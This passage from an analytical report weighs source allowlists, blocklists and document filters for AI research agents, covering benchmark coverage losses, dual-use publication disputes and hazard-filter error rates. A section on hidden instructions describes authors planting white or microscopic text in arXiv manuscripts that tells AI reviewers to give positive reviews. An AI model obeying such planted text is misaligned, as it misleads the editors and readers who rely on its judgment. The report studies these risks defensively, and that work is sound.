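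The comparison with web search also favors the fixed collection, because Hu and colleagues deliberately put every answer in it. The comparison shows how much an agent can gain from searching a small collection that is certain to hold the answer, but not how much the agent loses when the answer is missing.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarCatalyst*, kept the search method the same. They asked the researchers behind 207 computer science papers which earlier papers had advanced their projects or could have done so. They then tested whether agents, given the original research question, could find those earlier papers in a collection of about 191,000. When they also gave the agent a web search tool in one analysis, the share of credited papers in its top 20 went from 39% to 38% for broad questions and stayed at 47% for narrower ones.

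The web had little chance to help in this test, because a web result counted only if it matched a paper already in the collection. The test shows that an agent with a good collection gains almost nothing from using the web to find the same papers. It does not measure what the agent would lose without other kinds of document.

General search engines also do badly when someone needs a long list of relevant papers. For *ScholarQuest* (2026), Pan, Cheng and colleagues wrote 1,111 computer science queries and measured what share of the relevant papers appeared in each system's top 100 results. Google Search found 8.9% and Google Scholar 8.2%, while a simple search of a fixed collection based on arXiv found about 21%. The best agent with access to that collection found 31.2%. The systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of restricting sources. But an operator whose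 agent mostly compiles lists of papers would probably gain more from a good paper database than they would lose by giving up general web search.

### How memory can hide a loss

An agent that remembers the answer to a question will often get it right whatever the list excludes. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which introduced the benchmark of recent facts mentioned in the previous section, tested six models without tools on the older BrowseComp questions, which are supposed to require persistent browsing. Each model answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of them correctly at least once in four attempts. On the new questions, every model scored below 2% without tools.

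In the wastewater example, the model answered 40 questions without search. If the allowlist did no harm on those, the net loss of 12 answers fell entirely on the other 160 questions, so the loss there was 7.5 points, compared with 6 points across all 200. If a model could answer 44.5% of the questions without search, the same net loss would fall on only 111 questions and would be 10.8 points. An operator should therefore report the loss separately for questions that the model could not answer without search.

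Recent questions reduce the problem, but they will make a journal allowlist look worse than it would in ordinary use, because new findings tend to appear first in preprints, agency notices and news reports. It is better to include both old and new questions and report the results for each separately.

Models can score lower with a search tool that returns only irrelevant results than with no search tool. *LiveBrowseComp* also reports a test on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp that replaces the live web with a fixed collection and labels the documents that support each answer. The researchers removed all of those documents but left the search tool working. Six models then averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. One of them, MiniMax M2.5, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The irrelevant results had apparently led the models away from answers they already knew.

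An allowlist that leaves out the documents a question needs could make an agent do worse than the same model with no search tool. The effect would probably be smaller than in BrowseComp-Plus, where some of the remaining documents were included because they are misleading. Only a comparison with the no-search setting would reveal it.

A fixed collection like the one in BrowseComp-Plus would suit an experiment on domain lists well. Researchers could delete every document from unapproved sites, keep everything else the same, and measure the change in the score without interference from failed page loads or changes on the web. They would need a similar collection built around scientific questions, with protocols and agency reports as well as papers. BrowseComp-Plus itself was not designed to compare fixed collections with live search, and the removal test does not make that comparison.

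### What benchmarks built from papers leave out

All of these scientific benchmarks look for papers or for facts inside papers. An allowlist of paper databases and publishers can therefore do well on them even if it shuts out everything else a laboratory uses. Much of that other material is grey literature, meaning research material outside journals and books, such as agency reports, theses and technical manuals. Scientists also depend on sources that few people would call literature at all:

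- **Protocols.** A journal article may give a method in two sentences and leave the incubation times, volumes and common mistakes to a protocol on a laboratory's website.
- **Code and data.** The article describes an analysis, but a repository has the version that other people can run, along with reports of errors found since publication.
- **Patents.** Companies often describe a material or process in a patent and never publish it in a journal.
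- **Safety notices and supplier documents.** A manufacturer may have changed a reagent or withdrawn a faulty kit after the article appeared.
- **News.** Reports of an outbreak or a chemical spill can appear months before the first paper about it.

Systematic reviewers have long studied how leaving out unpublished evidence changes a review's results, mostly for clinical trials. A 2007 Cochrane review by Hopewell and colleagues found that published trials showed treatment effects about 9% larger, on average, than trials in the grey literature. In 2012, Hart, Lundh and Bero added unpublished trial data from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to 41 published analyses of how well drugs work. The drug looked less effective in 19 analyses, more effective in 19, and equally effective in 3.

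An estimate can change without changing the conclusion. In 2017, Hartling and colleagues examined reviews in child health and found that unpublished studies made up a small share of the evidence and rarely altered the results. They thought such studies were more likely to matter when there is little other evidence or when the published studies come from people with an interest in the outcome. The standard cautionary example is a 2008 study of antidepressants, in which Turner and colleagues compared journal articles with the FDA's records for 74 trials. About 94% of the published trials appeared positive, but the FDA's analysis found positive results in only 51% of all the trials.

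These studies suggest that an allowlist limited to journals will give the right overall answer to many medical questions but will sometimes make a treatment look much better than it is. This can be easy to fix. The FDA publishes many of its drug reviews on the same host as its drug labels, www.accessdata.fda.gov, so adding that host to the allowlist gives the agent a large body of evidence that journals lack. We can learn little about laboratory work from these medical studies, however, because a review that is missing one trial can still average the others, while averaging won't help a scientist who is missing an incubation time.

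An operator's own test needs questions that depend on these other sources. The best place to find them is a record of what scientists have recently asked, including questions they answered by phoning a supplier or searching a forum. Questions written from papers will have answers in papers. The operator can then record where each answer was found and calculate the loss for each type of source. The 6-point loss in the wastewater example might break down like this:

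| Where the answer is | Questions | Net answers lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles and preprints | 120 | 0 | 0 points |
| Agency reports | 40 | 2 | 5 points |
| Protocols, code and supplier documents | 40 | 10 | 25 points |
| All questions | 200 | 12 | 6 points |

Under this list, someone who only summarizes papers would lose nothing, but the person who runs the laboratory's equipment would lose a quarter of the answers in the third row. That 25-point loss is imprecise because the row has only 40 questions. It is still more useful to the operator than the average, because it shows which sources to add.

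### Tasks that lose little, and tasks that lose much

Agents restricted to an allowlist probably lose the least capability at looking up facts in published papers, provided the list gives them full texts and not just abstracts. Results from *EMBL AI Librarian* support this for the life sciences. Agents should also lose little at checking claims against the literature and at finding more papers on a familiar topic in a well-indexed field. For all three tasks, the open web mostly offers another route to documents the agents can already reach.

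Restricting sources is riskier when an agent searches for ideas from other fields. In *ScholarCatalyst*, 49.5% of the papers that participating authors credited came from outside the project's subject area. Nearly all of the credited papers are on arXiv, so a list that approves arXiv as a whole would keep them, but an allowlist built from the journals of one specialty could lose about half. A biologist who borrows a method from physics would have the same problem, and the missing papers would rarely appear in the reference lists used to build the allowlist.

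An agent may lose nearly all the benefit of outside evidence on questions about a database's contents if the database is not on the approved list, because papers are a poor substitute. On these questions in LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 37.5% without outside evidence and 36.2% with literature from Librarian. The researchers used fewer questions for the second score, so the difference may mean nothing, but there is no sign that the papers helped. Literature did help on questions about manipulating DNA and protein sequences, raising the score from 52.5% to 63.8%.

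Restricting an agent to an allowlist of journals is likely to make it considerably worse at troubleshooting experiments. With the literature, GPT-5.4 scored 73.1% on LAB-Bench's protocol questions, up from 69.4% without it but still below the 79.0% scored by human experts. These results don't measure how much the agent would have gained from laboratory websites and suppliers' manuals, where a scientist would usually look next. Patent searches, software problems and purchasing decisions depend even more on sources outside journals.

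Restricting sources could reduce an agent's performance most on questions about the last few weeks. The model has almost nothing useful in memory and few papers exist yet, so the answer may be only in an agency alert or a local news report. Approving the main health agencies would help with some of these questions, but an agent tracking a new outbreak would still miss reports from local authorities and newspapers that nobody had thought to approve.

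## Checking what hazardous material remains inside approved sources

Journals and databases usually qualify for a scientific allowlist through peer review or selective indexing, which mainly check quality rather than danger. A dual-use paper can do very well on these checks because the detail that lets another laboratory repeat an experiment also helps someone who wants to misuse it. An operator who approves a journal accepts everything its editors published, including a few papers that security experts wanted withheld.

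### Two disputes over publication

In late 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, reviewed two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus, one from Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. Both described viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) recounts that the board considered the work important for public health but advised in December that both papers be redacted because of the risk of bioterrorism. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that *Science* and *Nature* agreed in principle, on condition that the US government set up a mechanism to accompany the redactions.

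The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers and the members received unpublished data and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought neither paper would enable misuse in the near term, and that both could help health agencies watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse directly, and they doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of its data. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), accepted both recommendations in April (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, 2012).

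Both papers came out that year. An allowlist that includes *Science* therefore admits a paper that a third of the voting members still wanted to withhold after reading a late draft.

The second dispute concerned horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. In January 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a paper by a University of Alberta team that had assembled horsepox from synthetic DNA, and critics feared that someone could recreate smallpox in a similar way. The journal had sent the manuscript to a dual-use committee of editors and outside experts. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) quotes the publisher as saying that the committee unanimously supported publication because the work relied on known methods and might improve vaccines.

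*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) accepted that the experiment was harmless but called the wide publicity for its method an information hazard, meaning true information that can cause harm as it spreads. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative argued in *Risky Business* that publishers and funders had to take responsibility while government oversight lagged behind the technology.

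### What current US policy asks of journals

Current US rules are much stricter about funding than about publication. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on July 20, 2026, replaces the 2024 dual-use policy. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines as work that would make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. Work that might have such a result needs review by an independent body before it can receive funding. Purely computational research is still mostly allowed.

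The policy NIH announced on July 28 in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) only advises journals to consider review procedures for potentially dangerous work. It adds that editors "could consider" reviewing such manuscripts more strictly than usual. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. Some infectious-disease experts fear that the restrictions will weaken preparation for future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

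The policy does not withdraw papers already in print, and it can only encourage laboratories without US federal funding to follow it. A typical allowlist covers decades of papers from every country.

### How servers screen, and a count of what remains

Preprint servers vary in how closely they check for dual-use content. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, cite an analysis in which 68% of servers did some screening before posting a paper. bioRxiv, the main server for biology, runs a basic check for possible biosecurity risks. Its medical counterpart, medRxiv, used to decline work on pathogens with pandemic potential, but made an exception for the COVID-19 virus so that researchers could quickly share findings about new variants. Both also decline papers that might undermine public health measures, according to *The Story behind the Science*, a history of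 the two servers.

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much hazardous material is on bioRxiv. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025, and a keyword filter picked out 2,361 (4.5%). GPT-4.1 then scored each of the 1,000 most recent of these three times on 17 criteria, from 0 to 5. The researchers flagged the 232 preprints whose average score reached 3 on at least one criterion. If the same share applied to all 2,361, there would be about 550 flagged preprints, or 1% of the whole collection.

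That 1% is a rough guide to where a specialist should look, not a count of dangerous papers. No large group of experts checked the flags, and many of the flagged abstracts presumably describe ordinary public-health work. The flagging could also miss dangerous papers, since Sharma and colleagues point out that the most sensitive details are usually in the full text, supplements or code, which they did not examine.

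The count also depends heavily on the model doing the scoring. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b gave the screened preprints an average of 0.19, while GPT-4.1 gave them 1.16. The researchers measured consistency between runs with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The usual minimum is 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for firm conclusions. GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 on 8 of the 17 criteria and 0.80 on none. Its two lowest values, 0.33 and 0.40, were for criteria about practical detail. This is a problem for operators, because practical detail distinguishes working instructions from ordinary biology.

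The method does at least distinguish between subjects. The average score was 0.02 for 500 bioRxiv preprints that did not match the keyword filter and 0.001 for 500 random arXiv papers.

### A measured analogue from medical exams

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often a research agent limited to scholarly sources retrieves hazardous papers. The closest substitute is research on search-time contamination, where the text that the agent should not find is leaked exam answers. Wang and colleagues gave three commercial agents the first 100 questions of MedQA, a benchmark based on US medical licensing exams. They counted a leak whenever an agent visited a page containing both the question and its answer.

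| Agent | Questions with a leak | Accuracy with search | Accuracy without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 60% | 99% | 97% |
| Step Deep Research | 9% | 93% | 92% |
| Valyu Deep Research | 0% | 87% | Not available |

Valyu appears to search curated sources such as PubMed instead of the general web, and these sources don't include the websites that copy exam questions. It had no leaks in 100 MedQA questions, so its true leak rate on that benchmark is probably below 3%. On this result alone, restricting sources looks like excellent protection. Step's leak rate may be low for a different reason. Wang and colleagues suspect that its search engine favours Chinese pages and so finds fewer English copies of the questions.

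They then tested Valyu on PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed abstracts. It leaked on 78% of the questions according to the main text, or 65 of 100 according to the appendix. Both figures are at least as high as Gemini's rate on MedQA. Valyu's curated sources had protected it on the exam questions only because the answers were elsewhere, and did not protect it when the answers were in PubMed.

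An allowlist has the same limit with hazardous text, because it can exclude only what is outside the approved sources. A good scholarly search tool in some ways increases the risk. Valyu found the abstract behind a PubMedQA question, as a scientist would want, but a tool that is better at finding the right paper will also be better at finding a hazardous one.

The accuracy figures in the table do not show how much accuracy agents lose when limited to curated sources. The agents use different models, and the researchers ran Valyu in a fast mode to save money. Gemini answered 97% of the questions correctly without searching, so searching the web could have helped it with only three. Valyu has no score without search, so there is no way to tell how much of its 12-point gap from Gemini comes from its sources.

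Wang and colleagues did most of their work on an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, because they could see every step it took. They gave it 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian entrance exams, it found a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answer was correct 19% of the time just before it opened such a page and 79% of the time on the next step. Pages that contained the question but not the answer helped much less, raising accuracy from 14% to 26%. Copying a multiple-choice answer is far easier than following a laboratory procedure, so the comparison with hazardous text is loose. Still, the results suggest that a filter should focus on documents complete enough to use alone.

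### Whether published papers add anything

Some scientists think hazardous papers in journals are a small problem, because anyone able to use such a paper could find it and probably already knows most of what it contains. The horsepox researchers made a similar argument. According to CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, Evans said the team had described nothing unfamiliar to the field, and the journal's committee had reached much the same conclusion.

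The argument is strongest for experts. A virologist with a university library gains little from an agent that reads PubMed, and a filter that hides papers from the agent would mostly be a nuisance. But a paper that uses only known methods can still tell experts something new. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, called horsepox the largest virus anyone had assembled and took its assembly to show that probably no virus is beyond the reach of synthetic biology.

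The argument is weaker for people with less training. Smith and Sandbrink warn that detailed protocols reduce the need for tacit knowledge, the skill people normally learn by working beside someone who has it. Sharma and colleagues add that language models can summarize, translate and adapt technical detail for users who know little about the subject. A research agent also saves its user the work of finding and combining the papers.

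The NSABB and the *PLOS ONE* committee each judged manuscripts by whether they would enable misuse beyond what public information already allowed. An agent can collect fifty papers that would each pass that test and summarize for a non-expert what they have in common, and no journal can review that combination.

How much this helps a non-expert in practice remains uncertain. Sharma and colleagues did not measure it, and they acknowledge that a reader would still face technical, regulatory and safety barriers to making a weapon. An operator whose users are all trained virologists has fairly little reason to filter papers that those users can open themselves, but has much more reason to do so if it offers the same agent to the public.

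### Retracted papers and hidden instructions

Approved sources also contain retracted papers, a much more ordinary hazard. Journals usually leave a retracted article online with a notice, so agents limited to an allowlist can still read it, and models often don't know about the retraction. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access on 161 high-profile retracted papers. The models wrongly described 82% to 88% of these papers as not retracted. The opposite mistake was rare, with 55 false claims of retraction among 34,070 sound papers.

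*Dead Science Walking* (2026) reports similar results from two 2025 studies. In one, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, about 30 each, and never mentioned a problem. In the other, three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers.

The remedy is simple because the fetch tool can look up each paper's DOI in the retraction data from Crossref and Retraction Watch, a public database of withdrawn papers. The lookup misses papers without a DOI and any fraud that nobody has discovered yet. It hinders almost no research if the tool adds a warning instead of hiding the paper, since a scientist may have good reason to discuss a retracted result. *Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for checking the finished report:

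R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim).

A report with 40 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers, would score 0.95. Because retractions are rare, a system that cites broadly from PubMed may often score about 0.998. An operator therefore learns more by testing the agent on disputed subjects, where retracted papers are concentrated. A retraction warning doesn't keep hazardous content from being read, because the text remains available.

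Fabricated papers are harder to catch when nobody has retracted them. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment called BadScientist, in which language models acting as reviewers sometimes approved machine-written manuscripts that had no real experiments behind them. An agent is probably no better at spotting such papers. Journals with careful editors offer more protection than preprint servers do.

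Hidden instructions are rarer still, as far as anyone knows. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) documents cases on arXiv where authors hid commands to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, often as white or microscopic text. At least ten of the manuscripts contained a demand for a positive review, and others contained a request for acceptance. The July 2025 audit found only 18 such preprints in an archive of more than two million papers, though it may have missed some. Controlled studies show that hidden text can raise the scores AI reviewers give.

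These authors wanted a better review, not control of a research agent, but an agent that summarizes one of the papers could still overrate it. A fetch tool can compare the text it extracts with the text visible on the page and drop whatever a human reader could not see. That check will not catch subtler attempts, such as rewriting a paper without changing its scientific content, which raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points in one study.

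### Excluding individual records

An operator who wants to keep an approved source but remove its hazardous papers has to filter individual documents. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly argues that agents connected to biological databases need safeguards on the whole system as well as on the model.

The bluntest method is to exclude particular records. The operator either deletes them from a local collection or keeps a list of identifiers that the agent's search and fetch tools refuse. This works best when specialists are worried about a few dozen known papers, and excluding so few hinders hardly anyone. But excluding one record may not block the material, because the same paper may exist as a preprint, a free archive copy and a publisher's version, each at its own address and sometimes with its own identifier, and later reviews may repeat its main points. The list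 has to stay private, like a blocklist of hazardous sites. Nobody appears to have published error rates for this kind of exclusion.

Excluding a whole subject is easier but loses much more useful material, including papers on diagnosis and treatment. Excluding data from the training of biological models has a similar drawback. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving viral data out of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, made them noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses. The developers intended this, but it also makes the models less useful to vaccine researchers.

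### Filtering by topic

An operator can use a document filter without knowing in advance which papers are hazardous. Keyword filters take the least compute. Better filters use a classifier or a second language model to compare the text with a definition of hazardous material. Preferably, this is the same narrow definition that a blocklist needs, which covers working instructions. Many filters combine the two methods and run the slower check only on text that the keywords flag.

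Screening by keywords alone would block a lot of harmless work. In Sharma and colleagues' screen, GPT-4.1 flagged fewer than one in four of the preprints that keywords had caught. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, a classifier restored nearly half the documents that keywords had caught. Infectious-disease researchers would be affected most, because harmless papers in their field use much the same vocabulary as dangerous ones.

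There seem to be no published error rates for hazard filters on the pages a research agent retrieves. The nearest figures come from Wang and colleagues, who had the model DeepSeek V4 Pro look for leaked exam answers in retrieved pages. When people checked its findings on MedQA, about 95% were correct. On a smaller benchmark, all its findings were correct, but it missed one leak in six, a rate based on at most 12 cases. The model had the exact question and answer to look for, whereas a hazard filter has to recognize text it has never seen.

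Because hazardous pages are rare, a filter with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the pages it flags. Suppose an agent reads 30,000 pages a month and 30 of them are hazardous. A filter that catches 90% of the hazardous pages and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones will catch 27 hazardous pages, miss three, and flag about 120 harmless pages, so more than four in five of its flags will be mistakes. A stricter setting might catch 29 of the 30 but wrongly flag 2% of the harmless pages, which would block about 480 more harmless pages a month to stop two more hazardous ones.

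The operator can count false alarms by having someone read the flagged pages, but counting the hazardous pages the filter misses is much harder. If a specialist reads 600 random unflagged pages and finds none hazardous, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.5% of unflagged pages are hazardous. The filter could still be missing up to about 150 hazardous pages a month.

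Testing the filter on documents that specialists have already labelled is more informative. With 200 hazardous documents in the test set, a measured catch rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The set should include long papers, supplements and several languages, because otherwise a filter that checks only the first page or only English text will score too high. The test set is itself hazardous, so most operators should ask the filter's supplier or a specialist institute to run the test and report the results.

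If the filter replaces a blocked page with an empty one, it could mislead the agent in the same way as an empty list of search results. A short notice that the filter has withheld the text lets the agent report the gap, and the user can then ask a person to review the paper.

### Abstracts without full text

An operator can also let the agent read abstracts but not full papers, by approving a source such as PubMed and leaving out the hosts that hold the articles. This removes most methods sections, where the practical detail usually is. It doesn't remove everything, since Sharma and colleagues found their 232 flagged preprints from titles and abstracts alone. Apparently no one has measured how much hazardous detail survives in abstracts.

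The loss of ordinary research is large and predictable. In the wastewater example, coverage fell from 85% to 20% when the task needed full texts. The restriction may hardly affect someone mapping a field, but it will make the agent nearly useless for comparing laboratory methods.

A narrower version withholds a paper's full text only when the document filter flags it, and gives the agent the abstract instead. After a false alarm, the scientist loses the full text, including the methods section, but still has the abstract. The operator can also use a stricter filter, because each false alarm does less harm. The few papers whose abstracts are too detailed can go on the list of excluded records.

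### Graded access to biological data

Some of the most sensitive material is data, which a filter designed for prose may not recognize. Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much it would probably help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities, with tighter controls at each higher level.

| Level | Data covered, in broad terms | Main access control |
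|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | General data on viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | Data on the behaviour of viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| 3 | Data on the behaviour of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus | Screening before access |

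At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and only results that pass a check could leave. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, for patient records. An agent could presumably work the same way, submitting an analysis and receiving a checked summary without the raw data entering its context.

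The levels are still a proposal, so they have no published error rates. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the categories as hypotheses to test. For example, they assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially useful for dangerous purposes, although some models already predict a good deal from genetic sequences alone.

Graded access could cause problems like those seen with people's genetic records, where NIH committees can take months to decide on a request and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. Smith and Sandbrink also say that judging applicants by their institution's record can shut out researchers at less established institutions, and that controls may obstruct science without preventing misuse. To limit these problems, Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed response times, a route for appeals, public money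 for the secure computers, and no restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak.

*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, applies a similar idea to text. It recommends refusing the most dangerous category to nearly everyone and allowing a second category for verified scientists, although such verification is not yet used systematically for AI biosecurity.

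All 18 voting members of the NSABB agreed in 2012 that there was a critical need for a way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate use for them. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal would provide something like this, but only for newly created data. Any agent whose allowlist includes public archives would still have access to everything already in them.

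## Choosing between the lists, or combining them

An agent usually gives fewer correct answers with an allowlist than with a blocklist, but the allowlist keeps out some hazardous text that the blocklist would let through. An operator choosing between them can estimate how many correct answers the agent loses for each hazardous document it avoids reading, then check whether adding a document filter or another safeguard would give the same protection with fewer lost answers.

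### A break-even example

In an invented example of 1,000 tasks, an agent fails 60 more tasks with an allowlist than with a blocklist. The allowlist also takes 15 more hours of staff time and prevents 4 more hazardous exposures, meaning occasions on which the agent reads a hazardous document. That is 15 more failed tasks and 3.75 more staff hours for each additional exposure prevented, so the allowlist is the better choice only if preventing an exposure is worth more than that.

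If a completed task is worth $50 and an hour of staff time costs $60, the price is

(60 × $50 + 15 × $60) / 4 = $975 per prevented exposure.

Whether this price is worth paying depends on the value of preventing an exposure, which is the chance that the exposure would have contributed to harm multiplied by the size of the harm. For a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, if one exposure in a million would contribute to it, preventing an exposure is worth $1 million and the allowlist is well worth the price. If the chance is one in a billion, preventing an exposure is worth $1,000 and the two lists are almost equally good.

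Nobody knows these chances to within a factor of ten, and probably not even to within a factor of a hundred. There is little public evidence of attempted misuse. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* mentions that Anthropic reported finding cases where its systems could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and that some people were sceptical of the report.

The chance also depends on what the user could have found without the agent. Anthropic has run controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The difference between the groups measures what the model added. Similarly, preventing an exposure does little good if the user could find the page in a minute with an ordinary search, and much more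 if finding it would take weeks of expert reading.

### When approved sources hold half the hazardous documents

The example assumes that all 4 exposures under the blocklist come from sites outside the allowlist. If 2 of them come from journals that the allowlist also admits, the allowlist prevents only the other 2. Each prevented exposure then costs $1,950 (30 lost tasks and 7.5 hours), twice as much as before. An operator who values a prevented exposure at $1,000 would choose the allowlist in the original example but the blocklist in this one.

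The true price could be higher still, because an agent that can't read the open web will probably read more from the approved sources. If s is the share of the 4 exposures that come from approved sources, and k is how many times more often the agent reads those sources once it has nothing else, then

exposures prevented = 4 × (1 − k × s).

When s is one half and k is 1.5, the operator prevents 1 exposure in exchange for 60 tasks and 15 hours. When k is 2, the operator gives up 60 tasks and prevents no exposures. An agent would have a k of 2 if it used to do half its reading in approved sources and still opens as many pages as before.

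### An allowlist with reviewed exceptions

An operator can recover some of the lost tasks by letting people request pages from outside the allowlist:

1. The fetch tool refuses an address, and the software records the address, the question and the agent's reason for wanting the page.
2. The agent continues with other sources.
3. A reviewer opens the page outside the agent, then supplies that one document, adds its host to the list, or refuses.
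4. The software reruns the question if the document arrived.

Collecting the requests is better than stopping at each one, since some agents work alone for a long time. Weidener and colleagues' agent can run 20 research cycles by default without a human checkpoint in its fully autonomous mode.

Suppose people make 40 requests per 1,000 tasks, each request takes 20 minutes to review, and the requested documents recover 30 of the 60 lost tasks. The allowlist then loses 30 tasks and takes about 28 hours more than the blocklist, so each prevented exposure costs $800 instead of $975. If half of the recovered answers come too late to use, the cost is about $990, slightly more than without the reviews. For most requests, it is therefore more important that the review is fast than that it is thorough.

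Even with reviewed exceptions, an agent can still read hazardous papers in approved journals, and nobody will request a source they don't know exists. Reviewers can also get careless, and one who has approved the last 39 requests may not read the 40th closely. OpenAI has a similar worry about users who see frequent warnings.

### Open search with full text from approved sources only

In this design, the agent searches widely and sees titles, abstracts or short extracts from any source, but opens full texts only on approved hosts. Its report then lists the relevant documents it could not open, so a person can decide whether to read them.

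Anthropic's settings allow this split because each tool has its own domain field. The operator can give the fetch tool an allowlist and leave the search tool without a list. Adding a blocklist to the search tool might break the rule against combining allowed and blocked domains in one request, so the operator would need to test that setup. OpenAI's web search tool both searches and opens pages, apparently under one set of filters, so an operator would have to build the split with other software.

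Open search mainly keeps the agent from concluding that no research exists when a search returns nothing. With the journal allowlist in the wastewater example, the agent could read 13 of the 20 documents and tell the scientist about the other 7, which the scientist could probably open in a few minutes.

The design works badly for anonymous users because the agent gives them the address of every relevant page it could not open. Some abstracts and extracts are also detailed enough to be hazardous, and a false claim in an extract can mislead the agent as easily as one in a full article. Searching a scholarly index instead of the whole web reduces the problem with addresses but also hides most protocols and manuals.

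### Either list with a document filter

A document filter can work behind either list. The fetch tool checks the host first, then passes the text to the filter.

The filter from the earlier example catches 90% of hazardous pages and wrongly flags about 120 harmless pages in every 30,000. Used behind the blocklist, it prevents 3.6 of the 4 exposures over 1,000 tasks of 30 pages each. If one in ten of the harmless pages it withholds was essential, 12 tasks fail. Reviewing the flags at three minutes each takes about 6 hours.

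| Change | Extra failed tasks | Exposures prevented | Extra hours | Price per prevented exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist to allowlist | 60 | 4 | 15 | $975 |
| The same, with half the exposures from approved sources | 60 | 2 | 15 | $1,950 |
| Blocklist to allowlist with reviewed exceptions | 30 | 4 | 28 | $800 |
| Adding a filter to the blocklist | 12 | 3.6 | 6 | $270 |
| Then changing the blocklist to an allowlist | 60 | 0.4 | 15 | $9,750 |

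On these numbers, the filter has by far the smallest downside for the protection it provides. This remains true when hazardous papers are in journals, because the filter checks text from any source. Once the filter is working, adding the allowlist prevents little more.

The conclusion depends on the assumed catch rate. If the filter caught only half of the hazardous pages, its cost per exposure prevented would rise to about $480, and the cost of then switching to an allowlist would fall from $9,750 to $1,950 per exposure prevented. An operator should therefore test the filter before deciding that an allowlist is unnecessary.

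A filter also doesn't block information the model learned in training or can piece together from harmless documents. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organization RAND argues that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI. RAND recommends layers of safeguards, including screening orders for the materials a weapon would need, which still works after the agent's safeguards have failed.

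### Wider access for verified users

An operator can give most users a strict setting and open more sources to people it has vetted. The operator confirms each person's identity and institution, approves a stated purpose, issues separate credentials for the wider list, logs what the agent reads, and rechecks the approval periodically.

In a search tool such as Anthropic's, a request can narrow the organization's list but not widen it. If specialists and ordinary users share one organization account, its list has to be wide enough for the specialists, and every ordinary user's request has to narrow it. If a programmer forgets to include the narrower list, an ordinary user, such as a student, gets the specialists' access. Separate accounts, each with its own organization-wide list, avoid this problem.

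Verified access restores coverage to the people who lose most from strict lists. It does not protect against stolen passwords, dishonest employees, or reports forwarded to colleagues without approval. It can also exclude good scientists at little-known institutions. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends matching the controls to each tool's level of risk while maintaining equity. Here, that would mean asking for less proof when the sources are less dangerous.

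### Source controls in existing services

ChatGPT's deep research feature lets a user add sites in the message box and confine the research to them, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Turning on "Prioritize these sites, but allow full-web search" gives those sites more weight but leaves the rest of the web open. The user can also change the sources during the research. Connected apps, such as a company's document store, are available automatically if the workspace permits them, so an operator should check those as well as the site list.

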